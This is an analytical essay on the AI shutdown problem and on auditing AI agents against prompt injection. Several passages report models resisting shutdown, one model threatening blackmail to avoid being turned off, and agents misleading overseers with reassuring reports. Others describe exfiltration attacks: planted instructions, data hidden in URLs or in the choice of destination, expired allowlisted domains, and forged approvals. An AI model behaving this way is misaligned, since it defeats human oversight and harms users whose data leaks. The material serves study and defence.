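Soares and colleagues model the problem mathematically in three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down after a press, have no incentive to prevent or cause one, create only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal task.

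Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't achieve this. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 4, and the programmers are equally likely to press the button or not. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average. If disabling the button reduces its reward by 1, the agent will disable it and get 9. If shutting down is worth 16 instead, leaving the button alone is worth 13, and the agent can get 16 by making sure the programmers press it. It might even do harm to alarm them into pressing it. Unless both outcomes are worth the same, the agent can gain by influencing whether the programmers press the button.

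### Making the agent indifferent to the button

Keeping the two outcomes equal is difficult because the value of the task changes as the agent works. Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward for shutdown to match. Let U_N be the value of the normal task and U_S the value of shutting down properly. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

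f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The correction gives the agent the same expected utility whether or not the programmers press the button, so the agent has no incentive to change the chance of a press. If they press it, the correction is already fixed and the agent can only improve U_S, so it shuts down.

However, the technique makes every action worth E[U_N | no press, a], so before the programmers decide, the agent behaves as if they will never press the button. Soares and colleagues show two ways this can go wrong.

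In one example, the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery stop on command would take slightly more work. The agent won't do even that little extra work, because the correction cancels the penalty U_S gives for machinery that keeps running after a press, however large the penalty is.

In the other example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Heads is then the only outcome without a press, so the agent values building the arm at 10. An agent that can't reach the button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people shut it down.

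Under a later version, causal indifference, the agent considers both possible instructions and ignores its influence on which one it gets. Carey and Everitt (2023) explain in *Human Control* that this agent prepares to be shut down and avoids creating agents that can't be shut down. But it has no incentive to keep the person properly informed.

Both kinds of indifference fail in one example. A person wants the agent to shut down half the time, and manipulating that person increases the agent's reward for reasons unrelated to the button. The agent manipulates them and then obeys whatever they say. The manipulation sometimes stops the person from asking for a shutdown they would have wanted, and on average they end up worse off than if the agent always shut down. Indifference removes one motive for manipulation, but the agent can still harm people by manipulating them for another reason.

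### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in 2017 with the off-switch game. The agent tries to maximize what a person values but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or wait for the person to either approve the action or turn it off. The agent has a reason to wait because the person may know something it doesn't.

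Suppose a plan is worth +20 if it is good and −100 if it is bad, and stopping is worth 0. The agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the plan being good. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16. If the person can tell good plans from bad ones and stops the bad ones, waiting for the person's decision has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 = 14. The agent doesn't need a special rule to protect the person's off switch, because letting the person use it gives the highest expected value.

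This changes if the person makes mistakes. Let q be the agent's confidence that the plan is good and p the chance that the person makes the wrong decision. Waiting is then worth

20q(1 − p) − 100(1 − q)p

| Agent's confidence in the plan | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | When the agent stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −16 | 14 | Error rate above 32%; it turns itself off |
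| 95% | 14 | 19 | Error rate above 21%; it acts |
| 99% | 18.8 | 19.8 | Error rate above 4.8%; it acts |

An agent that is 99% confident will therefore bypass a person who is right 95% of the time. That makes sense if its confidence is justified, but a faulty agent can be very confident in a bad plan, and it then ignores the switch when people most need it. Carey and Everitt point to earlier work, which found that these agents may ignore instructions when the person giving them is less rational or when the agents' own initial beliefs are wrong.

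*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) solves the game for any beliefs the agent might have and any pattern of human mistakes. The agent's choice depends on only five statistics of those beliefs and mistakes, which makes its behavior easier to predict. But an overseer who distrusts the agent may not know what it believes.

### A working button and a false report

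In the calculation that gave 14, the person could recognize a bad plan. Suppose instead that they can learn about the plan only from the agent's report. The chances and values are the same, and the agent obeys every stop command.

If the agent reports honestly, the person stops the bad plans and the expected value is still 14. If it always reports that all is well and the person believes it, every plan goes ahead and the expected value is −16. In both cases the button works, and the agent never touches it and would shut down immediately if asked. But in the second case, the agent's reports give the person no reason to ask.

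More generally, if the agent hides a share d of the bad plans, the expected value is

14 − 30d

This falls below zero once the agent hides more than about 47% of them. The person would then do better to stop every plan, but they may not know how often the agent misleads them. If they knew that it always said the same thing, they could ignore the report as uninformative cheap talk and stop every plan, which would give them 0. That avoids the loss but gives up the 14 they could have gained with honest reports.

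The overseer needs e as well as the button, because another source of information makes the button useful again. Suppose the agent always says that all is well, but an independent monitor catches a share m of the bad plans and never raises a false alarm. The expected value is then −16 + 30m, which is positive if the monitor catches more than about 53% of the bad plans.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

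Carey and Everitt include the person's decision in their definition of a safe agent. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. Here H = 0 means the person requests a shutdown, S = 0 means the agent and any agents it created shut down, and U is the value to the person.

- **Obedience:** the agent always shuts down if the person requests it, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that this must hold even for requests the person wouldn't normally make.
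- **Vigilance:** the person requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know and how the agent really behaves, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down does no harm on average, so E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0.

The caution condition rules out a case that the other two conditions allow. An agent could make itself indispensable, for example by taking over an electricity network that would fail without it. A vigilant person would then have good reason not to shut it down, even if they regretted having started it.

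They prove that a shutdown instructable agent is beneficial, meaning that its expected value to the person is at least zero:

1. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, vigilance means that the person requests a shutdown, and obedience means that the agent complies.
2. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping.
3. The agent's expected value is therefore at least that of always shutting down, which caution makes at least zero.

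The agent that always reports that all is well is obedient and cautious, but a person who believes its reports is not vigilant. Given how the agent really behaves, its reports are uninformative and continuing is worth −16. A vigilant person would stop every plan and get 0, which is all the theorem guarantees. Getting the full 14 is possible only with informative reports, which the definition doesn't require.

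It also allows several kinds of manipulation. The agent may influence the person's mood, preferences or instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to make continuing worthwhile. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The agent may even manipulate people into being vigilant.

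Their definition covers the agent's behavior and its consequences, whereas Soares and colleagues ban *attempts* to manipulate. Behavior is easier to test than intentions. But vigilance depends on both the agent and the person, so an agent that is safe with an attentive engineer may not be safe with a tired one.

An agent could avoid harm without leaving people in control. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user's request and then does the opposite of what the user says. Because it has correctly worked out whether the user wants to continue, the conversation still ends when it should. But if the user came to care more about having their instructions followed, this chatbot would be worse than having no chatbot. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that is obedient and ensures vigilance remains at least as good as shutting it down, as long as a change in people's values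 and behavior doesn't make them less vigilant.

Building such an agent is much harder than defining one. Their proposed algorithm rules out any behavior that violates the three conditions, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what the person truly values. With that knowledge, developers could train the agent to pursue those values directly and would have much less need for a button. They suggest that debate between AI advisers, or tools for detecting lies, could help people come close enough to vigilance in practice.

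### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to make an agent defer to people however confident it is. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, with the largest weight first:

1. **Deference** is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts or turns itself off without asking.
2. **Switch access** falls if an action changes the chance that the off switch works.
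3. **Truthfulness** is +1 if every statement the agent makes is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution** falls if an action changes what people could still achieve afterward.
5. **Task reward** lies between −B and B.

One of the conditions on the weights is

2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

The left side is what the agent loses by not waiting, and the right side is the most it could gain in truthfulness, caution and task reward combined, so no task is valuable enough to justify skipping approval. This holds even if the person often makes mistakes, so the 99% confident agent that bypassed the switch in the off-switch game would wait here.

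Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create others, provided that the new agents inherit the same scores. If the agent learns the scores or plans imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the combined error. Someone could still tamper with the agent later. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever break the rules, because that would solve the halting problem of determining whether any given program eventually stops. It is feasible to check whether the agent breaks the rules within a limited number of steps.

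These guarantees cover the shutdown button better than they cover the agent's reports. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still leave people worse off, and that the five scores ensure a benefit only if people are vigilant and shutdown is harmless. Nayebi assumes these two conditions, which also appear in Carey and Everitt.

The truthfulness score would stop an agent from calling a bad plan good. But an agent that says nothing, or mentions only the tests that passed, makes no false statement and so gets the full score. If its task reward matched what the person wanted, it would still gain by warning them about a bad plan. But people need the button mainly when the reward is wrong, and then the agent may have no incentive to warn them.

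Soares and colleagues anticipated this weakness ten years earlier. They argued that penalties for deception give an agent a reason to look for ways to mislead people that don't count as deception under the definition. They would rather have an agent with no incentive to look for such loopholes. Nayebi would measure truthfulness partly with tests of factual accuracy. These tests currently work for short chats, and Nayebi leaves it to future work to extend them to agents that use tools for hours.

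### May an agent argue about its own shutdown?

An honest report also influences the decision to stop an agent. In the earlier example, the honest agent's warnings lead to a stop in 30% of cases, and its reassurances prevent one in the other 70%. A literal ban on influencing whether the stop button is pressed would therefore forbid the reports that make the button useful.

Elliott Thornley's 2024 version of the problem requires agents not to *try* to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. An agent could then answer questions truthfully as long as it wasn't aiming for a particular decision. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) keeps the ban on preventing shutdown requests but drops the ban on causing them, since it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

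A warning that a plan is dangerous should lead to a stop, and an agent that withheld the warning to stay neutral would be less safe. But the ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed was also meant to cover agents that do harm in order to get shut down. A rule could let agents encourage a stop with true and relevant information while forbidding threats and sabotage. The overseer would still need a way to tell whether the information was true and relevant.

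Thornley also proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects better results if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that expects better results from a press will try to cause it. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

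The reply works for an agent that gives real weight to human wishes, but an overseer who distrusts the model can't assume that it does. The argument from evidence also has the same weakness as the off-switch game, because a sufficiently confident agent may conclude that the person is mistaken. Thorstad's main claim is narrower than this reply. It is that the published arguments don't establish that it is hard to make agents stop before an existential catastrophe, because they rely on assumptions their supporters haven't yet defended.

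One technique that builds on Thornley's work trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. As Thorstad describes it, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid games to collect as many coins as possible for each possible game length, without preferring any length. In one example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, while the neutral agent presses it only half the time, no matter how many coins it misses. Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice for safety. It may still be worthwhile for an agent whose goals nobody can verify, since the agent would have less reason to mislead people to keep running.

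Anthropic limits the means its Claude models may use to influence others. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, as it stood in May 2026) allows Claude to express "strong disagreement through legitimate channels" and to refuse to join projects it finds morally abhorrent. Claude may not resist through lying, sabotage or attempts to escape its developers' control. If an appropriate person or body tries to stop an action or pause the model, Claude should not use illegitimate means to prevent this.

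| Source | May the agent try to avoid a stop? | May it try to bring one about? |
|---|---|---|
| Thornley | No | No |
| Thorstad | Not where its actions would lead to existential catastrophe | Yes |
| Carey and Everitt | Only if the person still stops it whenever that would be better | Yes, even if the stop is unnecessary |
| Askell and Carlsmith | Yes, by honest and legitimate means | Yes, by the same means |

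Askell and Carlsmith justify the limit by arguing that human control may prevent a disaster if a model has bad values, while little should be lost by accepting it if the values are good, because complying should rarely be catastrophic. People can't yet reliably tell which kind of model they have, so they ask for control either way.

The rule lets the agent argue for its own continued operation, and a capable model might win that argument even when it is wrong. Banning lies doesn't remove this risk, because a selection of true facts can also mislead. The constitution also forbids Claude from manipulating the people it answers to, but nobody has a precise test for where persuasion becomes manipulation. One precaution would be to stop the agent first and hear its case for resuming afterward, so that its arguments couldn't delay the stop.

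The protection also covers only legitimate overseers. If someone steals the model or bypasses Anthropic's official procedures, Claude no longer has to support their attempts to correct it. This exception is sensible, since otherwise Claude would have to obey a thief. But it requires Claude to judge who is legitimate, and an attacker might convince it that a genuine stop command is fake. Software that executes authenticated stop commands without relying on the model's judgment would reduce this risk.

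### Checking that an agent has stopped

After a stop command, the overseer also needs evidence that the agent has complied, and some of that evidence may come from the agent itself. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one setting will behave the same way in a similar one. The paper models shutdown as a set of states that the agent can't leave.

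There is a reassuring proof about agents that come close to maximizing a known reward. Suppose every strategy whose reward is within ε of the best possible shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. Then, in a sufficiently similar setting, every strategy within ε/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, as long as it doesn't "play dead". An agent plays dead if it enters a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but can be left. Without this exception, an arbitrarily small change to the setting could turn an agent that always shuts down into one that never does.

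For language models, Gunter and colleagues instead limit how quickly the chance of not shutting down can rise as inputs move away from those used in testing. This could help developers who keep real use close to their test conditions, but it helps less when an agent faces very different situations.

The meaning of "shut down" is unclear for an agent that acts in the world. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent in charge of a building site should stop every machine at once, which might endanger people nearby, or keep running long enough to make the site safe. If an agent has passed work to other agents, they may keep running after it stops. Stopping an agent, like revoking a grant, doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

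### How models respond to shutdown instructions

Experiments have tested whether language models interfere with a shutdown and whether they try to influence the person behind it. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in which thirteen models solved a series of math problems. Each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a message that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

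OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time after the researchers clarified that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. When they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, the rate fell to 2%.

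The original instructions conflicted because the models had a task to finish and nobody had told them that shutting down mattered more. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt also explained how to comply, by continuing to request the next problem. It also disappeared when the prompt gave the reason for the shutdown, even though that reason was replacement by a more capable system. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions rather than a drive for self-preservation. Such resistance is still a problem for an overseer who has to stop an agent quickly and may not word the command perfectly.

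In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues (2025) let Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. The supervisor still had the right to decide, but Claude tried to influence the decision through the content of a message. A rule that controlled only who could shut the model down would not have prevented the threat.

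Thorstad cautions against drawing broad conclusions from such experiments. The math study used only one kind of task, shutting down would have prevented no serious harm, and most of the resistance after the first clarification came from one model. The models date from 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Both experiments looked for open resistance, so they would have missed a model that obeys every stop command but keeps reporting that all is well.

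## Testing for content that sets the destination

Outside text can determine what an agent's call reaches even when a check has approved the call. The check examines the name in an argument, but the call's effect also depends on how other software handles that name and the text beside it. An auditor therefore has to compare what the check approved with what the call actually did.

The noninterference test suggests a basic procedure:

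1. Fix the user's request t, and put invented secrets in a test copy of the agent's environment.
2. Run the agent with outside content u, then again with different content u′.
3. Record every program the agent started, every machine it contacted and every account it changed.
4. Compare the runs. Under the strict form of the split, any difference in what the agent reached is a failure. Under the weaker form, only an effect outside the allowed set A(t) is a failure.

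The record in step 3 should come from network and system logs, because the agent's reply may look normal. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested agents that automatically fetch previews of web addresses. Planted text caused an unintended network request about 89% of the time, while the user still received a harmless-looking answer. Checks on the answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Network monitoring raised no false alarms in the control runs.

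A language model's output can vary between runs on the same input, so each comparison needs many runs. If 300 runs produce no failure, the failure rate for that content is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The rate could be higher for content an attacker has optimized, so these tests can find leaks but can't prove that none exist. Content can set a destination in several ways, so the auditor also has to vary different things in step 2.

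### Content that another program carries out

The text of a file helps set an action's destination if another program later runs the file, because the text then determines which machines that program contacts and which files it changes. A configuration file can have the same effect without containing any code, for example by naming the server that receives a company's backups.

Even a request that seems to involve only reading can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger began by asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to summarize a web page. This happened in up to 80% of his attempts. Anthropic told him that the behavior was working as designed.

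To find such cases, an auditor can list every program that later reads each content field and note whether it only displays the text or also interprets it. The auditor then plants a harmless instruction in the field, such as a request to a test server they own. If the request arrives, a program carried out the instruction. The server should keep listening after the agent finishes, because a scheduled job might not run the instruction until days later.

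Software can often parse a database query and reject the dangerous kinds. In tests by Ameur and colleagues, 34 attacks altered a query. INTENTFLOW let 24 of them through when it checked only values and sources, and none when it also parsed the query. The parser rejected queries that change data, combine separate results, or chain several commands.

General-purpose code is harder to test because no parser can work out everything a program will do. An article from O'Reilly distinguishes permission to run code, which a fixed rule can grant or refuse, from what the code does once it is running. Controlling what running code does requires a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on outside connections. OpenAI runs the small apps that ChatGPT builds in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent. A sandbox has an allowed set of machines that the code can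 contact, and the code's author can still choose among them.

### Addresses that carry data

A web address identifies a server but can also contain other text, such as search terms. Loading the address sends all of it to the server, whose owner can usually read it in a log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that planted text could get an agent to load an address containing the user's private information. The request might happen in the background, as part of loading an image.

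An address can both set where a request goes and carry content. PACT classifies the whole address as a target, so an address that an agent builds from web text fails the trust check. But an address can also leak data that the system trusts, such as the user's own records. Stopping that requires a rule about who may read the data, like the labels in FIDES.

Host names, the part of an address that identifies a machine, can carry data too. Looking one up sends the name to a server that the domain's owner may control, even if the agent never opens a page there. *Claude Code*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes such a leak through network commands that the agent could run without asking. Anthropic reported fixing it in June 2025.

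To test for these leaks, the auditor keeps the request and the outside content fixed between runs and changes only the invented secret. If an address or host name changes too, the agent may be sending out information about the secret. The auditor doesn't need to decode the address, because the difference is enough to justify a closer look.

A list of trusted websites gives only partial protection. As OpenAI points out, a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. INTENTFLOW follows redirects before it compares the destination with its list. It also detects addresses that imitate a familiar name with similar-looking characters.

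OpenAI's solution checks whether the exact address was already public. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations or accounts, builds an index of public addresses. ChatGPT can automatically load any address in the index, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning. The check limits what an address can disclose, but it doesn't show that the page is trustworthy.

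Anthropic uses a similar restriction. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Claude's page-fetching tool may open only exact addresses that the user entered or the search tool returned. He also reports that Ayush Paul found a hole in the design, so an auditor should test the rule as implemented rather than rely on its description.

### Information in the choice of destination

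Exact matching prevents an agent from writing a secret into a new address, but the agent can still choose among existing ones. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that 36 public addresses would be enough to represent every letter and digit. Someone who sees which addresses the agent visits, and in what order, could then read a message.

A single choice among k approved destinations carries at most log₂ k bits, so the choices in n calls can carry at most

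n log₂ k bits

With 16 recipients, each choice carries 4 bits, so 32 calls can carry 128 bits, the length of many encryption keys. The table shows the effect of tighter limits.

| Approved destinations | Calls | Most information the choices can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 128 bits |
| 4 | 32 | 64 bits |
| 16 | 8 | 32 bits |
| 4 | 8 | 16 bits |
| 1 | 32 | 0 bits |

Cutting the number of allowed calls to a quarter also cuts the limit to a quarter, while the same cut to the number of allowed recipients only halves it. A cap on calls is therefore the stronger measure here, but it has to cover all of a user's tasks, or the agent could send the rest of the message in the next task. Even with a single recipient, an agent that can make anywhere from 0 to 32 calls can convey about 5 bits (log₂ 33) by how many it makes.

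Embrace The Red also suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. For 32 calls and 16 addresses, this reduces the maximum from 128 bits to about 46, because the agent runs out of addresses after 16 calls. It hardly helps with a large set of addresses. With 1,000 addresses and the same number of calls, the maximum falls only from 319 bits to 318.

These figures assume that the attacker sees every choice in order. The owner of a website with all the addresses could see this in the site's log. An attacker who can read only one of 16 approved mailboxes, and sees only how many of the 32 messages arrived there, learns at most about 5 bits. An auditor should therefore record the number of destinations and who can observe each one. To look for an actual leak, they can repeat the task with two different secrets and test whether the sequence of destinations reveals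 which secret the agent had.

Limiting the number of bits doesn't limit the damage a single choice can do. Four bits can select the worst of 16 recipients, and one bit would have decided between Alice and Bob in the earlier loose-grant example. The user can sometimes remove the choice by giving a criterion. If the user asks for the cheapest option, Lim and colleagues' SPILLWAY refuses an irreversible action on anything that isn't the cheapest in the tool's own listing. A seller who controls a listed price could still influence the result.

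### Approved destinations that change hands

An allowed set usually contains names, such as domains or email addresses, and a name can get a new owner. Researchers at the security company Noma Labs demonstrated this in 2025 with Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with customer records. Their account, which Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*, describes an attack in four steps:

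1. An outsider puts instructions in a public contact form, and Salesforce stores them with the inquiry.
2. An employee later asks the agent to answer the inquiry.
3. The agent follows the planted instructions, collects customers' email addresses and puts them in the web address of an image.
4. Loading the image sends the data to the server named in that address.

Salesforce defended against the last step with a security policy that listed the domains from which its pages could load images and blocked most others. But one of the 22 listed domains had expired. The researchers bought it for $5, and the policy still treated it as trusted. According to O'Reilly's article, the transfer looked to every security control like legitimate traffic to a trusted domain.

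Noma Labs reported the problem on July 28, 2025 and published it on September 25. Salesforce regained control of the domain and, according to The Hacker News (2025), released patches that prevent its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The new control also depends on a list that Salesforce has to keep up to date. The researchers described a demonstration and reported no theft of customer data by anyone else.

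In this case, the planted text didn't need to get a new name onto the list. The check confirmed that a name x was in the allowed set, but the data went to whoever owned x at that moment. A safer rule also requires

owner(x, now) = owner(x, when approved)

A related safeguard in INTENTFLOW would not help here. It computes a digital fingerprint of each approved call and refuses to run the call if the fingerprint has changed. The sale of the expired domain would not change the text of a call to that domain, so the fingerprint would still match.

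An auditor can find these weaknesses without running the agent. For each entry on the list, they record who owns it, when the registration expires, who is responsible for renewing it and whether anything still uses it. Unused entries should be removed because they add risk without any benefit. The same review should cover other names that can pass to someone else, such as a former employee's mailbox.

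A domain can also be too broad to identify a destination, even when its owner never changes. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could contact only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's service for developers. Researchers at Prompt Armor showed that planted text could get the agent to upload files there using an attacker's account, which gave the attacker access to them even though the domain was approved. On a shared service, the allowed set has to specify the account as well as the domain.

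### False context that makes a destination look authorized

Outside text can also misrepresent who approved an action. For example, an email might ask an agent to issue a travel refund and claim that the department head has agreed. The refund may be proper or fraudulent depending on whether that is true.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, analyze such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum. The theory holds that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the norms of the situation. The paper, from May 2026, extends this to an agent's actions and describes each one in five parts:

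- **sender**: who made the request
- **receiver**: who gets the result
- **subject**: whose data or interests are involved
- **information type**: what the agent would disclose or do
- **transmission principle**: the authority or conditions that permit it

For any of these parts, an attacker can supply a false value that would make the action appropriate if it were true. In the refund example, the email may give a false transmission principle by claiming an approval that never happened. The receiver can be visible the whole time.

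Filters for suspicious wording do little to catch content that sets an action's destination. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, and only one claimed that the user's assistant already had authorization to reply. They tested two classifiers, Prompt Guard and its successor, which had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. These scores are unsurprising because the classifiers were trained to spot typical injection phrases, which the emails avoided. Even a perfect detector of authorization claims couldn't tell from the wording which claims were true.

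In a second test, the user asked only for a task such as summarizing emails, and the agent had instructions to send messages when appropriate. Another model wrote emails meant to make sending a reply seem authorized, and revised them after each failure. It had three attempts of up to 15 rounds each at each of 150 scenarios. The agent sent an unauthorized email in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. The most common successful method was to invent an earlier message from the user. The best emails also worked on three other models, in 63.3% to 92.6% of cases.

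Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. An appendix gives a short proof for one pair of situations:

1. In one situation the approval is genuine, and in the other an attacker has forged it. The agent has exactly the same evidence in both.
2. Any policy must therefore act with the same probability p in both.
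3. It carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p. The two error rates always add up to 1.

The proof covers every policy, including a check that never reads the context, but it shows only that such a check has a drawback, not that attacks can get past it. If the user asks only for a summary, the allowed set contains no outgoing email, so the check blocks every email and p = 0 however convincing the forged message is. The check would have stopped every successful attack in the second test, since each one required the agent to send an email. No software outside the model checked the call in that test, so the 96.7% measures how well a model can judge context by itself.

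The check also blocks actions when the approval is real, as ROPE did when it blocked the payment of an electricity bill. Whether the check is worth using depends on the stakes. Suppose 99% of refund requests like this are genuine, refusing a genuine one costs $10 in extra work, and paying a forged one costs $2,000. Paying them all loses an average of 0.01 × $2,000 = $20 per request, while refusing them all loses 0.99 × $10 = $9.90. If a forgery cost only $500, paying would lose $5 and would be the better policy, at least until attackers noticed and sent more forgeries.

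The paper's title is stronger than its proof supports. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the proof doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, and that the problem goes away if the system has a trusted way to verify the claim. For example, the system could look up the refund in the company's approval records or ask the department head. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work more independently, and no single verification method works for every claim.

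A check can ignore context only when the user's request is specific enough to determine which actions are allowed. If the user tells an agent to handle all refunds, the allowed actions include refunds to many people, and whether each refund is proper depends on facts that aren't in the request. Someone or something then has to evaluate the context, and the argument applies fully to any claim the system can't verify.

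To audit this, a tester can write pairs of cases with identical emails claiming approval, where only one case in each pair has a genuine approval on file. The tester should report the share of false claims the agent acts on and the share of genuine ones it refuses. If the two add up to about 1, the system has no useful evidence about which approvals are real. A total well below 1 means some form of verification is working.

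Agents can also misjudge what they are authorized to do when nobody is attacking them. In another test in the paper, a colleague's email asked for a task the user had approved and for a message to an outside contact, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A check on recipients could enforce the same rule without relying on the model to follow it.

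### Harm inside a permitted action

The remaining failures don't change the destination. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies "near-target prompt injection", which aims for a result that closely resembles a correct one but contains an error or something harmful. In one task from its benchmark, NTBench, released in October 2026, a user asks for a recurring payment of the amount they usually pay for Spotify. One attack changes the amount from the correct 50 to 51, and another keeps the amount but moves the payment to the next day. The money goes to the right account in both cases.

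For each task in the benchmark, a language model started from a correct result and proposed small harmful or incorrect changes, along with instructions intended to cause them. Gong and colleagues compared these instructions with ordinary injections that pursue an unrelated goal, such as changing the user's password. Each attack had three attempts, and the table shows how often at least one succeeded on AgentDojo.

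| Model | Unrelated goal | Near-target, incorrect | Near-target, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |

On AgentDyn, the incorrect changes succeeded in 16.5% to 43.4% of cases, while attacks with unrelated goals succeeded in at most 6.3%. The pattern also held for tasks without tools, such as answering questions about a document. On those tasks, incorrect changes succeeded 36.7% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 3.2% for attacks with unrelated goals.

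A model that refuses to change a password may therefore still pay the wrong amount. But the agent results don't measure how well the split works, because the agents had no defenses beyond the models' own training. Some of the attacks also changed the route, for example by deleting a code repository that the user only wanted to mark as a favorite. A check on operations could have stopped those attacks. The comparison is also not entirely even, because for changed tool calls, a near-target attack counted as successful if the agent made the call, while an unrelated attack had to produce the intended effect.

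Limits on content work best when the content has a fixed form. In Ameur and colleagues' tests, INTENTFLOW blocked all eight attacks that changed the date of an event, because it could compare the date with the user's request. The 24 attacks that got past it all changed free text. Fan and colleagues did not design PACT to prevent harmful text in a permitted field.

The Spotify payment can't be checked against the request alone, because the user never stated the amount. A spending cap of 60 would allow a payment of 51. The system would have to find the previous Spotify payment in the bank's records and check that the amounts match. Requiring the amount to come from the transaction history isn't enough, because the attacker's instruction was in the subject line of another transaction in the same history. AuthorityFlow addresses this problem by dividing tool output into passages.

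Free text rarely has a single correct value to compare it with, but an auditor can still plant a plausible false fact in a source, see whether it reaches the final message, and ask what the recipient could do because of it. A wrong meeting time in a summary may waste an hour of John Doe's time. If he pays invoices based on these summaries, a wrong account number in the body sends money to a stranger, even though the email itself reached the right person. The payment then needs a check on the account that is separate from the check on the email.

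## Which alignment failures fall on each side

An email that gives John Doe a wrong account number and an accurate summary that goes to a stranger can both do harm, but different checks would stop them. The same comparison works when there is no attacker and the agent itself lies, cheats or goes beyond its task. It takes two questions:

1. Would a perfect check on destinations have prevented the harm, whatever the content?
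2. Would a perfect check on content have prevented it, whatever the destination?

A perfect destination check would block every operation and destination the principal did not mean to permit, without looking at the content. A perfect content check would block anything false, misleading, incomplete or harmful, wherever it was going. Neither exists, but an overseer can learn what a real check has to examine by working out which of the two would have helped with a given failure.

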